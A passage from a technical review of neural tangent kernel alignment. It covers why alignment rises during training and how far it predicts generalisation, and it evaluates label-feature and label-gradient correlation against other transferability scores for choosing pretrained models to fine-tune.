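Kernels differ greatly in scale between architectures. Shu, Dai and colleagues compare two linear networks, each with L weight matrices of size n × n. One adds the matrices' outputs and the other applies the matrices in sequence. On suitably standardised data, both kernels are on average multiples of the identity matrix, so they have the same shape, but the multiple is Ln for the first network and Lnᴸ for the second. For L = 3 and n = 10, these are 30 and 3,000. In the DARTS space, the kernel's trace was about 24 times larger for the deepest architecture than for the widest. The architectures found by five well-known searches that train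 networks all had traces close to the widest one's.

Normalising removes the difference in scale but not in how fast the kernels change. Mok and colleagues followed groups of 200 architectures from NAS-Bench-201 through the first ten epochs. LGA rose sharply in the most accurate group, rose slightly in the middle group, and stayed flat in the least accurate group. Much of what distinguishes good architectures therefore appears only once the kernel starts to adapt to the labels.

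The training procedure also affects this change. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) found, across several architectures, that larger learning rates led to higher alignment at the end of training. Two runs of the same network that start from the same weights, and so have the same alignment before training, can therefore end with different alignments.

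## Why does alignment rise during training, and does the rise improve generalisation?

As a finite network trains, gradient descent strengthens its NTK most in the direction of the labels it is fitting, which raises alignment and lets the network fit those labels faster. The adapted kernel generalises better than the initial one on some tasks but worse on others.

### How the kernel changes

Kopitkov and Indelman (2019), in *Neural Spectrum Alignment*, trained a fully connected network to predict the value of a Mona Lisa image at a given position. The network had six layers and 264,193 parameters. They trained it on 10,000 random positions for 600,000 steps. During training, they recomputed the NTK matrix and measured how much of the label energy lay on the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

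This share grew during training, and the network's output stayed almost entirely within the span of the strongest eigenvectors. The fixed-kernel formula for one gradient step, applied with the current kernel, explained about 90% of the change in the outputs. A kernel therefore describes training fairly well if one keeps updating it. Deep networks aligned more strongly than shallow, wide ones with a similar number of parameters. The kernel also became more aligned with the target in all the other experiments, which covered real-world datasets and several losses and optimisers.

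Baratin, George and colleagues (*Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, 2020) tracked VGG19, a large convolutional network, as it learned CIFAR-10. They computed the NTK separately on batches of 100 training images and 100 test images, giving 1,000 × 1,000 matrices because the network has ten outputs. Centred alignment with the labels rose on both the training and test images. The NTK is a sum of kernels, one per layer, and alignment passed 0.5 for the kernels of several intermediate layers. It was lower for the very top layers, which the researchers could not explain.

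The spectrum also became more peaked. By the time the network fitted every training image, the largest and the average eigenvalue had both grown more than a hundredfold, and the large eigenvalues had grown faster than the small ones. The effective rank, which is 1 for a matrix with a single non-zero eigenvalue and r for a matrix with r equal ones, fell to less than a tenth of its initial value, and 40 of the 1,000 eigenvalues came to account for more than 70% of the trace. This change in the spectrum can by itself produce part of a rise in alignment, since a kernel with a more peaked spectrum can reach a higher score. The rest comes from the eigenvectors turning towards the labels.

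Scaling up a kernel a hundredfold speeds up training even if its shape stays the same. In *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, Shan and Bordelon (2021) separated the effect of the kernel's growth from that of its change in shape. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 units to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and compared it with simulated training under the initial NTK and under the initial NTK scaled up to the final kernel's norm. The network's training loss fell faster than in either simulation, so the change in shape must account for some of the speedup.

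### Two layers without a nonlinearity

Shan and Bordelon explain the change in shape with a linear network, which is simple enough to follow by hand. With one hidden layer, the output is f(x) = aᵀWx, where the matrix W turns the input into hidden values and the vector a combines them. The gradient with respect to a is Wx, and the gradient with respect to W is axᵀ, so the NTK is

Θ(x, x′) = (Wx)·(Wx′) + ‖a‖² x·x′.

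The second term treats all input directions alike. The first can come to favour some of them.

Suppose the labels are y = s β·x, where β is a vector of length 1 and s sets the size of the labels, and suppose the inputs have equal variance in every direction. If the initial weights are small, the outputs are close to zero at first and the residual is close to the labels. Gradient descent with very small steps then follows

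dW/dt ≈ s aβᵀ,  da/dt ≈ s Wβ.

W changes only by gaining multiples of aβᵀ, so the only thing that changes is its response to the direction β. That response, Wβ, grows in proportion to a, and a grows in proportion to Wβ. They reinforce each other, both grow like eˢᵗ, and they become nearly equal, while W's response to every other direction keeps its small initial size. Soon W ≈ aβᵀ, and the kernel becomes

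Θ(x, x′) ≈ ‖a‖² [x·x′ + (β·x)(β·x′)].

The new term is the product of the two labels, up to a constant. Training has added a copy of the ideal kernel.

With H hidden layers, the copy has weight H. If there are at least as many examples as the input has dimensions, D, the kernel's eigenvalue along the labels is H + 1 times each of the other D − 1, so

A = (H + 1)/√(D − 1 + (H + 1)²).

(For labels other than ±1, ‖Y‖² replaces m in the definition of A.) With 100 input dimensions, a kernel that treats all directions alike has A = 0.10, and training raises it to:

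| Hidden layers | A after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.71 |

The formula explains why alignment stays below 1 however long training lasts, and why it ends higher in deeper networks. Shan and Bordelon also found higher alignment in deeper ReLU networks trained on digits, and Baratin and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied depth and random seed.

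For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Shan and Bordelon give an approximate argument, which assumes that the network is so wide that no unit switches on or off for any example during training. The part of the NTK that comes from the output weights then grows about m/2 times as fast along the labels as along an average direction, where m is the number of examples. The part that comes from the hidden weights grows equally in all directions. Simulations matched both predictions. In networks with one output per class, each output's kernel aligned best with the labels of its own class, which cannot happen in linear networks.

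The linear model explains faster fitting but not better generalisation. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) shows that for a linear network with small initial weights, kernel regression with the NTK gives the same function whichever point in training the NTK is taken from. The initial kernel, despite its low alignment, therefore makes the same predictions on new inputs as later kernels. Any improvement in test error must come from something that linear networks lack.

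### Alignment before the loss falls

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan also worked out when the alignment happens. In the two-layer linear network, the kernel turns towards β in a time of about 1/s, however small the initial weights are. The loss starts to fall appreciably only after a time of about

(1/s) log(s/σ²),

where σ sets the size of the initial weights. For s = 1, this is 4.6 when σ = 0.1 and 9.2 when σ = 0.01. With small enough initial weights, the kernel has finished turning before the loss curve shows any progress, and afterwards it only grows in scale. They call this silent alignment.

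The network's outputs hardly change while the NTK is changing direction. Once only the NTK's scale is changing, the outputs follow the same path as under a fixed kernel, though at a varying speed. The trained network therefore computes the same function as kernel regression with its final NTK, even though the NTK changed a great deal during training.

In a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten 0s and 1s, alignment levelled off around time 50, while the loss and the kernel's scale began to change around time 300. Regression with the final NTK, but not the initial one, reproduced the network's predictions on test images. A residual network trained on 100 CIFAR-10 images gave similar results. In deeper linear networks, reducing the scale σ of the initial weights delays alignment and the fall in loss by the same power of σ, so the two are not separated as cleanly. Alignment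 still came first in simulations.

These experiments used whitened images, which are transformed so that the data vary equally in every direction. Without whitening, the early updates push W towards Σβ instead of β, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. For example, if two inputs are uncorrelated with variances 4 and 1, and β = (0.6, 0.8), the kernel first turns towards (2.4, 0.8), which is 35 degrees away from β. It then has to turn towards β while the loss is falling, so the alignment is no longer silent.

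To test this, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan whitened 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to different degrees and trained a ReLU network on each version. The less they whitened the images, the longer alignment took to settle and the worse the final NTK reproduced the network's predictions. Because they varied the whitening directly, the results are causal evidence that unequal variances weaken silent alignment. Ordinary images are not whitened, so a clean separation into two phases is a special case. Even on the least whitened images, the final NTK reproduced the network's predictions much better than the initial one did.

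### Alignment with labels that mean nothing

The mechanism does not require the labels to follow a pattern. In Shan and Bordelon's analysis of ReLU networks, alignment with the labels rises even though they are random and no method can predict them.

Their idealised model of an adapting kernel makes this easy to see. The model takes gradient steps on the outputs and, at the same time, changes the features in whichever way most reduces the next step's loss. If r is the residual and γ is the speed at which the features change, the matrix K + γrrᵀ stays constant throughout training. The residual starts at Y, if the initial outputs are zero, and ends at zero, so the final kernel matrix is

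K_final = K₀ + γYYᵀ

for any labels at all. Applying this with γ = 1 to the four-point kernel gives:

| Labels | A before | A after | YᵀK⁻¹Y before | YᵀK⁻¹Y after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0.534 | 0.925 | 2.86 | 0.74 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.076 | 0.849 | 20 | 0.95 |

Before training, both measures distinguish the labelling that matches the similar pairs from the one that splits them. After training, they rate the two labellings almost equally. With the adapted kernel, each point's label in the labelling that splits the pairs can be predicted correctly from the other three points, but only because the kernel already contains that point's label.

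The inverse quadratic form is no more reliable than alignment here, because in this model its final value is below 1/γ for every labelling. Arora and colleagues' bound on test error applies only to kernels that do not depend on the training labels, so it gives no guarantee for the trained NTK. Cristianini and colleagues had the same problem in their earlier reweighting experiments.

A rise in alignment is evidence about generalisation only if it appears on examples that the network did not train on. Baratin and colleagues randomised some of the training labels of VGG19 and left the test labels intact. While test accuracy was still improving, alignment was much higher on the test images than on the training images. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a kernel that fits the true classes keeps only about a quarter of its alignment when it is measured against training labels that are half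 random. But a kernel that was only memorising would align better with the training labels than with the test labels, so the network had learned the true classes before it fitted the noise.

The alignment of the individual layers also tended to peak when test accuracy did. The effective rank on the training images fell while the network was learning and rose again once it began to overfit. In another test, Baratin and colleagues mixed 10,000 ordinary digit images with 1,000 difficult examples, which were either digits with random labels or Japanese characters. Alignment rose faster and higher on the ordinary digits. This evidence is correlational, so it does not show that a network without the rise in alignment would have done worse.

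### Swapping the kernel

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to answering that question. They first trained LeNet on labels from the 500th eigenvector of its initial NTK matrix, and measured the unnormalised alignment of the first 1,000 eigenvectors before and after training. All the values grew because the network's gradients became longer, but the value for the 500th grew far more than any other. The relative values of the rest hardly changed. The kernel therefore changes mainly in the direction of the training labels.

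They then trained three models on labels from the 400th eigenvector:

- an ordinary ResNet18;
- its linearised version, with the initial NTK;
- a linearised version with the NTK of the fully trained ResNet18.

The two linearised models differ only in their kernel, so the kernel must cause any difference in their results. Training loss fell much faster with the trained kernel than with the initial one, but test accuracy was far lower, and about as low as the ordinary network's. The adaptation of the kernel therefore caused both the network's fast training and its poor generalisation. Test accuracy dropped steeply even with kernels taken after only a few epochs of training.

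When the task was to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, the same kind of adaptation greatly improved test accuracy for some models. This helps explain why ResNet18 was the most accurate of the three networks on that task even though its initial kernel fitted the labels worst.

The experiment refutes the general claim that a rise in alignment improves generalisation, although no natural dataset has labels made from an eigenvector of the initial kernel. It does not show what distinguishes the tasks on which adaptation helps. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that adaptation hurts when the task does not fit the network's inductive bias (its built-in preference for some functions over others), but they give no way to tell in advance whether a task fits.

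### Larger learning rates

Baratin and colleagues noticed that larger learning rates strengthened the alignment. When they cut the rate from 0.01 to 0.003, the effective rank still fell early in training, but to a level about three times higher. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* connects this with the edge of stability. The sharpness of the loss is the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. During gradient descent, it typically rises to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then oscillates around that value. For squared error, the sharpness is nearly the NTK's largest eigenvalue divided by m. Kopitkov and Indelman had seen the same relation, though they did not name it. The largest eigenvalue in their network grew whenever they lowered the learning rate.

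In the 2025 experiments, networks started from the same weights and trained at different learning rates until they reached about the same loss. Networks trained at larger learning rates ended with higher alignment, and most of the difference arose while sharpness was falling. In one 48-step stretch of training a fully connected network on 2,000 images, sharpness fell during only 12 steps. Alignment rose by 0.057 in those 12 steps and dropped by 0.015 in the other 36.

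The two-layer linear network shows why. Once its hidden layer has settled on a single pattern, the outputs are cv, where c is the length of the output weights and v lists the hidden layer's response to each example. The kernel matrix is

K = c²XᵀX + vvᵀ,

with the inputs as the columns of X. The sharpness is roughly proportional to c², so the limit 2/η puts a limit on c². But the outputs cv have to match the labels, so a smaller c requires a longer v, and v points along the labels. A larger learning rate therefore moves weight from the data's own pattern, XᵀX, to the labels. If c² is at its limit, doubling the learning rate halves c² and doubles ‖v‖², which makes the label term four times as important relative to the other.

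Falling sharpness and rising alignment might still have a common cause. The 2025 work tested this with a smooth approximation to gradient descent that averages out the oscillations and replaces them with an explicit penalty on sharpness. Alignment ended up lower when the researchers switched the penalty off partway through training than when they left it on. This is causal evidence that pressure towards low sharpness raises alignment with the training targets.

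The evidence that the rise in alignment improves generalisation is weaker. Test loss improved after the oscillating period in which alignment rose, but both were observed in the same runs, and the learning rate can affect test loss in other ways. The paper also reports that YᵀK⁻¹Y falls suddenly as the sharpness drops, and cites Arora and colleagues' bound to argue that this favours generalisation. The bound does not support that argument, because the kernel here has adapted to Y.

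### Stronger feature learning

Dividing the network's output by a constant γ also controls how much the kernel changes. When γ is large, the parameters have to move further to produce the same outputs, so the kernel changes more before the network fits the data. When γ is very small, the kernel hardly changes.

Shan and Bordelon trained a residual network on 100 CIFAR-10 images with several values of γ, where a larger γ means stronger feature learning. The loss fell at similar rates for all values at first. As the kernel began to align, the loss fell faster with a larger γ, and the final alignment was higher. Because they set γ themselves, the experiment shows that stronger feature learning causes higher alignment and faster fitting, but it does not cover test error.

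Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues varied γ from 0.00001 to 100,000 in several kinds of network, tuning the learning rate separately at each value. At large γ, the last layer's kernel aligned with the task while the loss was still on its plateau, as in silent alignment. Test accuracy improved as γ increased and then levelled off. At very large γ, the networks needed long training to reach that level.

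Earlier experiments, which reused a fixed training set, had found that strong feature learning lowers accuracy. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues instead drew fresh examples at every step. The difference in results is consistent with the random-label argument. A network that never sees an example twice has little opportunity to adapt its kernel to chance patterns in a particular sample, so its alignment should be nearly the same on training batches and new data. Varying γ shows that feature learning can raise accuracy in this setting, but it also changes the whole course of training, so we cannot determine how much of the gain is due to alignment.

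### Delayed generalisation

In grokking, a network reaches perfect training accuracy while its test accuracy stays near chance, and generalises only much later. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues proposed that such a network first fits the training data with nearly fixed features and generalises once its features begin to change. According to *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026), the main ingredients of this proposal are a factor that slows feature learning by scaling the output, and the initial NTK's alignment with the labels. Researchers can induce grokking by using output scaling to slow the hidden layers, which is causal evidence that the speed of feature learning matters but does not test alignment directly.

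Chou and colleagues divide a network into an encoder, which computes features, and a readout, the final linear layer that turns features into predictions. They followed both in networks that learned modular addition, the composition of permutations, and the parity of three hidden bits out of 40. They tracked the encoder by measuring the smallest number of dimensions needed to keep the classes separable. This measure improved steadily, and between 5% and 50% of its total improvement on test examples came before test accuracy began to rise, so the features had been changing from the start. They conclude that a sudden switch from fixed to changing features does not describe grokking well.

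They also measured the last layer's alignment separately on training and test examples. Before grokking, training alignment was well above test alignment. The gap was typically largest after training accuracy became perfect but before test accuracy began to rise, and it shrank towards zero as the network generalised. In versions of the same tasks without delayed generalisation, the gap was much smaller. Training alignment alone would therefore have given a high score long before the network could generalise.

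The kernel for the readout weights depends only on the encoder, because the gradient of the output with respect to those weights is the feature vector. The gap therefore directly shows that the features separated the training examples by label better than the test examples. Chou and colleagues instead read it as a sign that the readout learns in a direction biased towards the training data. The comparison is also correlational, since nobody closed the gap to see whether generalisation would come sooner.

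*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) examines what the kernel learns in such a task. In a small network trained on arithmetic modulo 29, the final NTK had two groups of 56 strong eigenvectors. One group matched waves in the inputs a and b, and the other matched waves in a + b and a − b. The second group's match was weak at the start and rose smoothly until about the end of grokking. Waves in a + b describe the general rule of addition, so a kernel that has learned them can carry over to unseen pairs of numbers, unlike one that has merely copied the training labels. This evidence, too, comes from observing training without intervening in it.

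Test accuracy can improve while a network's kernel adapts increasingly to label noise. Chou and colleagues trained a network on partly wrong labels and saw its test accuracy fall and then recover. During the recovery, the last layer's alignment with the noisy training labels overtook its alignment with the clean labels.

### A score that falls as the network learns

Nikolaou and colleagues use a trace-normalised score, spectral position, that falls during training while alignment rises. It dropped by orders of magnitude as language models learned to predict stories and image models learned to predict pixels. Larger models reached lower spectral positions and lower losses.

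The two results are compatible because alignment uses the fixed labels, while spectral position uses the current gradient of the loss, which shrinks along every pattern the network has already learned. For the four-point kernel with labels (1, 1, 1, −1), if the kernel is fixed, the initial outputs are zero and the learning rate is 0.5, alignment stays at 0.381. Spectral position falls from 0.25 to 0.05 in five steps, because by then nearly all the remaining error lies on the weak eigenvectors. A low spectral position late in training can therefore be a sign of progress.

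Feature learning contributes to the fall in spectral position. Nikolaou and colleagues trained only the last layer, on top of frozen layers that were either taken from a trained model or random. The trained layers led to a lower spectral position at every model size. They controlled which features the last layer received, so this is causal evidence for the effect. In fully trained models, the squared length of the gradients also grew about tenfold, which partly made up for the weakness of the remaining eigenvectors and kept the loss falling.

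The link to performance is correlational. The ordering by model size remained when Nikolaou and colleagues held the strength of feature learning constant across widths, so differences in that strength do not explain the ordering. They write that establishing the mechanism would require intervening on the spectrum itself, for example by holding spectral position fixed during training.

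## Can alignment choose the best pretrained model to fine-tune?

Alignment can narrow a large collection of pretrained image classifiers to a useful shortlist, but its rankings are unreliable from one target task to the next. Later comparisons have not reproduced the lead it had over other methods in its first benchmark. It has not been tested for choosing among large language models.

Fine-tuning continues training a network that has already learned one task from a large dataset, this time on a new task that usually has far fewer examples. The new task normally has different classes, so the network gets a new final layer. Public hubs now hold hundreds of thousands of pretrained models (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026, *ModelLens*), too many to fine-tune them all and see which does best. A transferability score is a number computed from a pretrained model and some labelled examples of the target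 task. It is useful if it ranks models in the same order as their accuracy after fine-tuning.

### Why fine-tuning might suit a linear approximation

An untrained network's kernel changes a lot during training, which is one reason its initial alignment is a poor guide to the best architecture. Deshpande and colleagues expected fine-tuning to be different because a pretrained network's weights tend to stay close to their starting values. They cite Mu and colleagues, who observed that a linear approximation, though inaccurate in general, can describe a network correctly throughout fine-tuning.

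If the NTK stays nearly constant during fine-tuning, the NTK at the pretrained weights governs the whole process, and YᵀΘY estimates how fast the training loss falls at first. The theory does not show that a high YᵀΘY implies a low test error, so the case for using it to select models depends on experiments.

### Label-gradient and label-feature correlation

Deshpande and colleagues propose two scores. Label-gradient correlation (LGC) is YᵀΘY on labelled examples of the target task. Label-feature correlation (LFC) replaces each example's gradient with its features h(x), the activations that feed the final layer:

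LFC = YᵀΘ_F Y,  with Θ_F(x, x′) = h(x)·h(x′).

The two kernels are related because the gradient for a layer's weights combines two vectors. One is the layer's input h(x), and the other is the signal g(x) that comes back from the layers above. That layer's contribution to the NTK is

(g(x)·g(x′)) (h(x)·h(x′)).

LFC keeps only the final layer's second factor. To justify this, Deshpande and colleagues assume that g is uncorrelated with h. Under this assumption, each layer's contribution to YᵀΘY is a constant times the LFC of that layer's inputs. Strictly, the argument requires g to be uncorrelated with the label times h, because the label appears in the same average.

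LFC is exact when the new final layer's weights all start at zero. The layers below it then have zero gradients, so the whole NTK at the first step is the feature kernel.

Both scores need normalising before they can compare networks. With L as the ±1 label matrix, and Θ̄ and L̄ as the mean entries of the two matrices, the normalised LGC is

Σᵢⱼ (Θᵢⱼ − Θ̄)(Lᵢⱼ − L̄) / (‖Θ − Θ̄‖_F ‖L − L̄‖_F),

and the normalised LFC has Θ_F in place of Θ. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the entries of the two matrices, which explains the scores' names. Like Mok and colleagues' label-gradient alignment, it centres entries instead of features.

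When every class contributes the same number of images, this measure differs from centred alignment ρ only in its denominator. The numerators are the same because all rows of L have the same mean. The denominator is never smaller than the one in ρ, and it is larger when some images are more similar to the rest of the sample than others are.

To keep scoring fast, Deshpande and colleagues use at most 25 images per class. For LGC, they take the gradient of only the last convolutional layer and project it at random to 10,000 dimensions. This projection roughly preserves inner products, with a typical error of about 0.01 for two gradients of length 1.

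### The 2021 benchmark

Deshpande and colleagues built their collection of 30 models from eight source datasets. One is ImageNet, and the others cover aerial photographs, places, food, logos, landmarks, plants and animals, and products. The smallest has 25,200 images (aerial photographs) and the largest has 1.8 million (places). The researchers trained ResNet-101 and DenseNet-169 on each dataset, once from scratch and once starting from ImageNet weights, except on ImageNet itself, where they trained each architecture only once.

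They also trained one multi-domain model on all eight datasets. The datasets share most of its weights, but each has its own batch normalisation layers, so choosing a starting point means choosing one of eight sets of these layers.

The eight target tasks included textures, flowers, pets, cassava disease, flood depth and defects in magnetic tiles. For each task, they fine-tuned every model with three learning rates and kept the best result. They repeated this with only 20 and 5 images per class, and added birds, cars and logos as targets in these few-shot settings.

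Only a few models per task beat an ordinary ImageNet model, and the gains were larger with little data. On the land-use task, just one model beat the ImageNet model, whether with all the data or with 20 images per class. A score that finds those few models therefore avoids a lot of wasted fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning the 30 models in order of their LFC or LGC scores would reach the best one in fewer than 7 trials on average, compared with 15.5 for a random order. For the multi-domain model's eight options, the average was below 3, compared with 4.5 for a random order. LFC also had the highest average rank correlation with accuracy after fine-tuning. As one would hope, the model with the highest LFC on the land-use task was one trained on aerial photographs from a different dataset.

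The next table gives computing time as a multiple of the time taken to fine-tune an ImageNet ResNet-101 once. The totals include fine-tuning the three highest-scoring models. LEEP is an alternative score that uses the source model's predictions.

| Method | Scoring, full data | Total, full data | Scoring, 20 per class | Total, 20 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all 30 | – | 48.17 | – | 41.67 |
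| LFC | 0.41 | 5.56 | 1.09 | 5.44 |
| LGC | 8.65 | 12.54 | 15.26 | 18.66 |
| LEEP | 0.02 | 5.03 | 0.03 | 3.88 |

With LFC, the search takes about a ninth of the time needed to fine-tune every model on the full data. LGC takes far longer to compute and did not rank the models better. This weakens the link to NTK theory, because LGC follows more directly from the theory and LFC is an approximation of LGC. However, LGC used one layer's gradients and a random projection, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test the full NTK.

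Feature Metrics, a score that measures how sparse a model's features are without using the labels, selected better models than LFC and LEEP when the full target data were available. It did worse with little data.

### What the rival scores compute

LEEP applies the original classifier, final layer included, to the target images, which gives each image a probability for every source class. It uses these probabilities and the target labels to estimate how often each target class goes with each source class, then predicts the target labels from these estimates. The LEEP score is the average log-probability of the correct label. It is 0 if the source classes identify the target classes with certainty. With two target classes of equal size, it is −0.69 if the source predictions carry no information about them. An older score, NCE, is computed the same way but uses only the most probable source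 class for each image. NLEEP replaces the source classes with clusters of features, so it also works for models without a classifier.

The H-score compares the spread of the class means with the spread of all the features. *Transferability Metrics for Object Detection* gives the formula as tr(Σ⁻¹Σ_B), *Transferability Metrics for Object Detection* (2023) writing Σ for the covariance matrix of the features and Σ_B for that of the class means. For two classes of equal size, this is the share of the labels' variance that linear regression on the features explains. In terms of the centred feature kernel it is

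H = Σ (vᵢ·Y)²/m,

where the sum runs over the eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues. Alignment multiplies each label energy by its eigenvalue, whereas the H-score counts all of them equally.

LogME, introduced in *LogME* (2021), is the log-probability of the labels under a Bayesian linear model of the features. For a kernel matrix K of the features it is, up to a constant,

−½ Yᵀ(K/α + I/β)⁻¹Y − ½ log det(K/α + I/β),

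with α and β set to the values that make it largest. The first term is the inverse quadratic form from Arora and colleagues' bound with a noise term added, so weak directions count against a model but not without limit. The second term penalises features flexible enough to fit many different labellings.

PARC is the method most similar to LFC. For every pair of images, it measures the distance between their features and the distance between their labels, then computes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. Because it uses ranks, a few very large similarities cannot dominate the score.

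These scores can behave quite differently, as the four-point kernel shows. LEEP is missing from the table because it needs a source classifier. For PARC, the distance is 1 minus the similarity.

| Score | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| LFC | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| PARC | 1 | −0.5 |
| H-score | 1 | 1 |

Both labellings get a perfect H-score, because three independent feature directions are enough to fit any balanced labelling of four points. The same happens when features outnumber images. ResNet-101 has 2,048 features, so with 25 images from each of two classes, a linear regression fits almost any labels exactly. *Newer is not always better* (Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder, 2021) traced the H-score's poor results to bad estimates of the covariance matrix. Using a regularised estimate instead made the H-score competitive with LogME and 3 to 10 times faster to compute.

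### Comparisons by other researchers

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Transferability Estimation*, tested LFC while introducing a score of their own, TransRate, which estimates the mutual information between features and labels. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks from 10 or 11 source datasets on each of 12 target tasks. Cai and colleagues tested LFC on eight image tasks five years later. Both used weighted τ, a version of Kendall's τ in which pairs that include a top model count for more. The table gives the average over target tasks:

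| Score | Huang and colleagues, 12 targets | Cai and colleagues, 8 targets |
|---|---|---|
| LFC | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| NCE | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| LEEP | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| H-score | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| LogME | 0.64 | 0.23 |

LFC did much worse than the H-score and LogME in the first comparison and about as well as every other score in the second. Each paper proposes a competing method, which came out ahead, but that conflict of interest doesn't extend to how LFC compares with LEEP or LogME. Neither paper tested LGC.

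Individual scores varied widely around the averages. In the first comparison, LFC reached 0.89 on pets and 0.81 on CIFAR-100 but fell to −0.69 on aircraft, where following it would have been much worse than choosing at random. In the second, its score on aircraft rose to 0.28, while its score on a dataset of textures fell from 0.37 to −0.72. The two comparisons used the same target tasks but different candidate models, so a good result on one target is little evidence that LFC will do well on that target with another collection of models.

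LFC did no better when Huang and colleagues held the source dataset fixed and compared seven ImageNet architectures. On CIFAR-100 its weighted τ was −0.07, against 0.87 for LEEP. It was more useful for deciding how many layers of a single network to transfer. It ranked all the candidate layers correctly in 3 of 15 experiments, more than LogME or the H-score but fewer than TransRate, which did so in 9. Most of these experiments had only four candidates.

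As another baseline, Cai and colleagues asked the language model GPT-5 to recommend models for each dataset without running any of them. It averaged 0.20, the same as LFC. Their system, ModelLens, learns from 1.62 million published results which kinds of model do well on which kinds of data. It averaged 0.37 without running any candidate on the target data, and 0.61 when it could also use the candidates' features. The features therefore hold information about transfer that the published results lack, but LFC alone captures only a little of it.

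### How stable are such rankings?

The disagreement between the two comparisons is typical of the field. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (2022), Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues built 715,000 experiments by varying the collection of models, the target dataset and the measure of success. They compared LEEP, NLEEP, LogME, the H-score and GBC (which measures how much the classes overlap in feature space), but not LFC.

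For choosing a source dataset in image segmentation, LogME was the best score in 56% of experiments and NLEEP in 4%. For choosing an architecture in image classification, NLEEP was best in 73% and LogME in 17%. The ranking of the scores changed most when the target dataset changed. In the segmentation experiments, rankings of the five scores on two different targets had an average rank correlation of only 0.23. This instability is hard to see in the papers that introduced the scores. *LEEP* (2020) reported that LEEP beat the H-score in 16 of 23 cases, but LEEP was the best score in only 1% of the classification experiments.

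A high correlation can also come from an easy benchmark. In *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) examined the benchmark that most of these scores use, which contains 11 ImageNet networks. ResNet-152 was the best of them on 8 of 10 datasets. A fixed ranking of the networks, roughly from largest to smallest, had an average weighted τ of 0.91 without using the target data, while LogME, the best of the actual scores, had 0.57. When Singh and colleagues removed the largest members of each family, every score fell below 0.6 on all but two datasets.

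The benchmark of Deshpande and colleagues has less of this problem, because its 30 models come from two architectures of similar depth and differ mainly in their training data. But it has no fixed-list baseline either. A list that put the models with ImageNet weights first might have done well, and LFC's rank correlation is hard to judge without that comparison.

Small samples add more noise. Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, used seven scores, including PARC, to rank ResNet-18 networks for eight medical tasks. They repeatedly drew subsets of the target data, keeping the class proportions the same. With 5% of a breast ultrasound dataset, about 27 images, LogME ranked the network trained on blood cell images first for some subsets and last for another. All seven scores agreed poorly with the true ranking, even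 on the full data.

LFC uses at most 25 images per class, so for the flood-depth task, which has two classes, it is computed from at most 50 images. Deshpande and colleagues found that more images improved LFC's choices, but that 25 per class were enough to find good models among the top three. They did not report how much the ranking changed from one sample of 25 images per class to another.

The true ranking of source models also varies. In the medical experiments, the blood-cell network came 3rd, 6th or 10th after fine-tuning, depending on which ultrasound images Claßen and colleagues used. When the target was blood cells, every source model reached an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.99, so the ranking reflected tiny differences. No score can predict such an order, and a low rank correlation on a task like this matters little when choosing a model.

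### How LFC can rank a worse model first

Some of LFC's errors follow from its formula. The simplest arises because centring the entries does not remove a shift in the features, as the earlier example of two points with a single feature showed. Many networks have features that are never negative, so their mean feature vector is far from zero, and two equally good models can get very different scores. Centring the features instead would remove this error with almost no extra computation, but none of the comparisons above included this change.

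Differences in feature scale cause a related error. Huang and colleagues note that feature scale can vary a lot between pretrained models, and they rescale each model's features before computing TransRate. LFC's denominator also cancels a model's overall feature scale, but not differences in scale between its features. As with ρ, variation unrelated to the labels lowers the score even if a classifier can ignore it. For a model with one feature equal to the label and another that is pure noise with standard deviation s, LFC is 1/√(1 + s⁴), which is 0.71 for s = 1 and 0.11 for s = 3, while the H-score with plenty of data is 1 in both cases. LFC's sensitivity to scale is not always a fault, since gradient descent learns large features first, and with little data a model may never learn the smaller ones.

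A few large eigenvalues can dominate the score for the same reason. With C classes of equal size, the centred label matrix has C − 1 equal nonzero eigenvalues, so LFC reaches 1 only if the features separate all the classes equally strongly. If the features separate ten classes perfectly but one distinction, say animals against vehicles, has an eigenvalue ten times as large as each of the other eight, LFC drops to 0.58.

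This can reverse a ranking. Consider a task with four equal classes and two models:

| Model | Features | LFC | Best accuracy with these features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Separate two pairs of classes, but not the classes within a pair | 0.58 | 50% |
| B | Separate all four classes equally, plus noise with three times the eigenvalue | 0.50 | 100% |

LFC ranks model A higher. Having many similar classes in a task explains at most some of such errors. LFC did badly on aircraft and cars in the first comparison, but its best result there was on pet breeds, which are also hard to tell apart.

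The remaining problem is that fine-tuning may change the features. If the target dataset is large or the learning rate is high, the weights can move far enough for the linear approximation to fail, and LFC then measures features that the finished network no longer has. Model A in the table might learn to separate the classes within each pair. In the experiments on untrained networks, the one with the lowest initial alignment became the most accurate for a similar reason. Changes in the features would also be consistent with Feature Metrics overtaking LFC on full data but not with few images, although Deshpande and colleagues did not measure how far the weights moved.

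### Does fine-tuning a language model behave like a kernel method?

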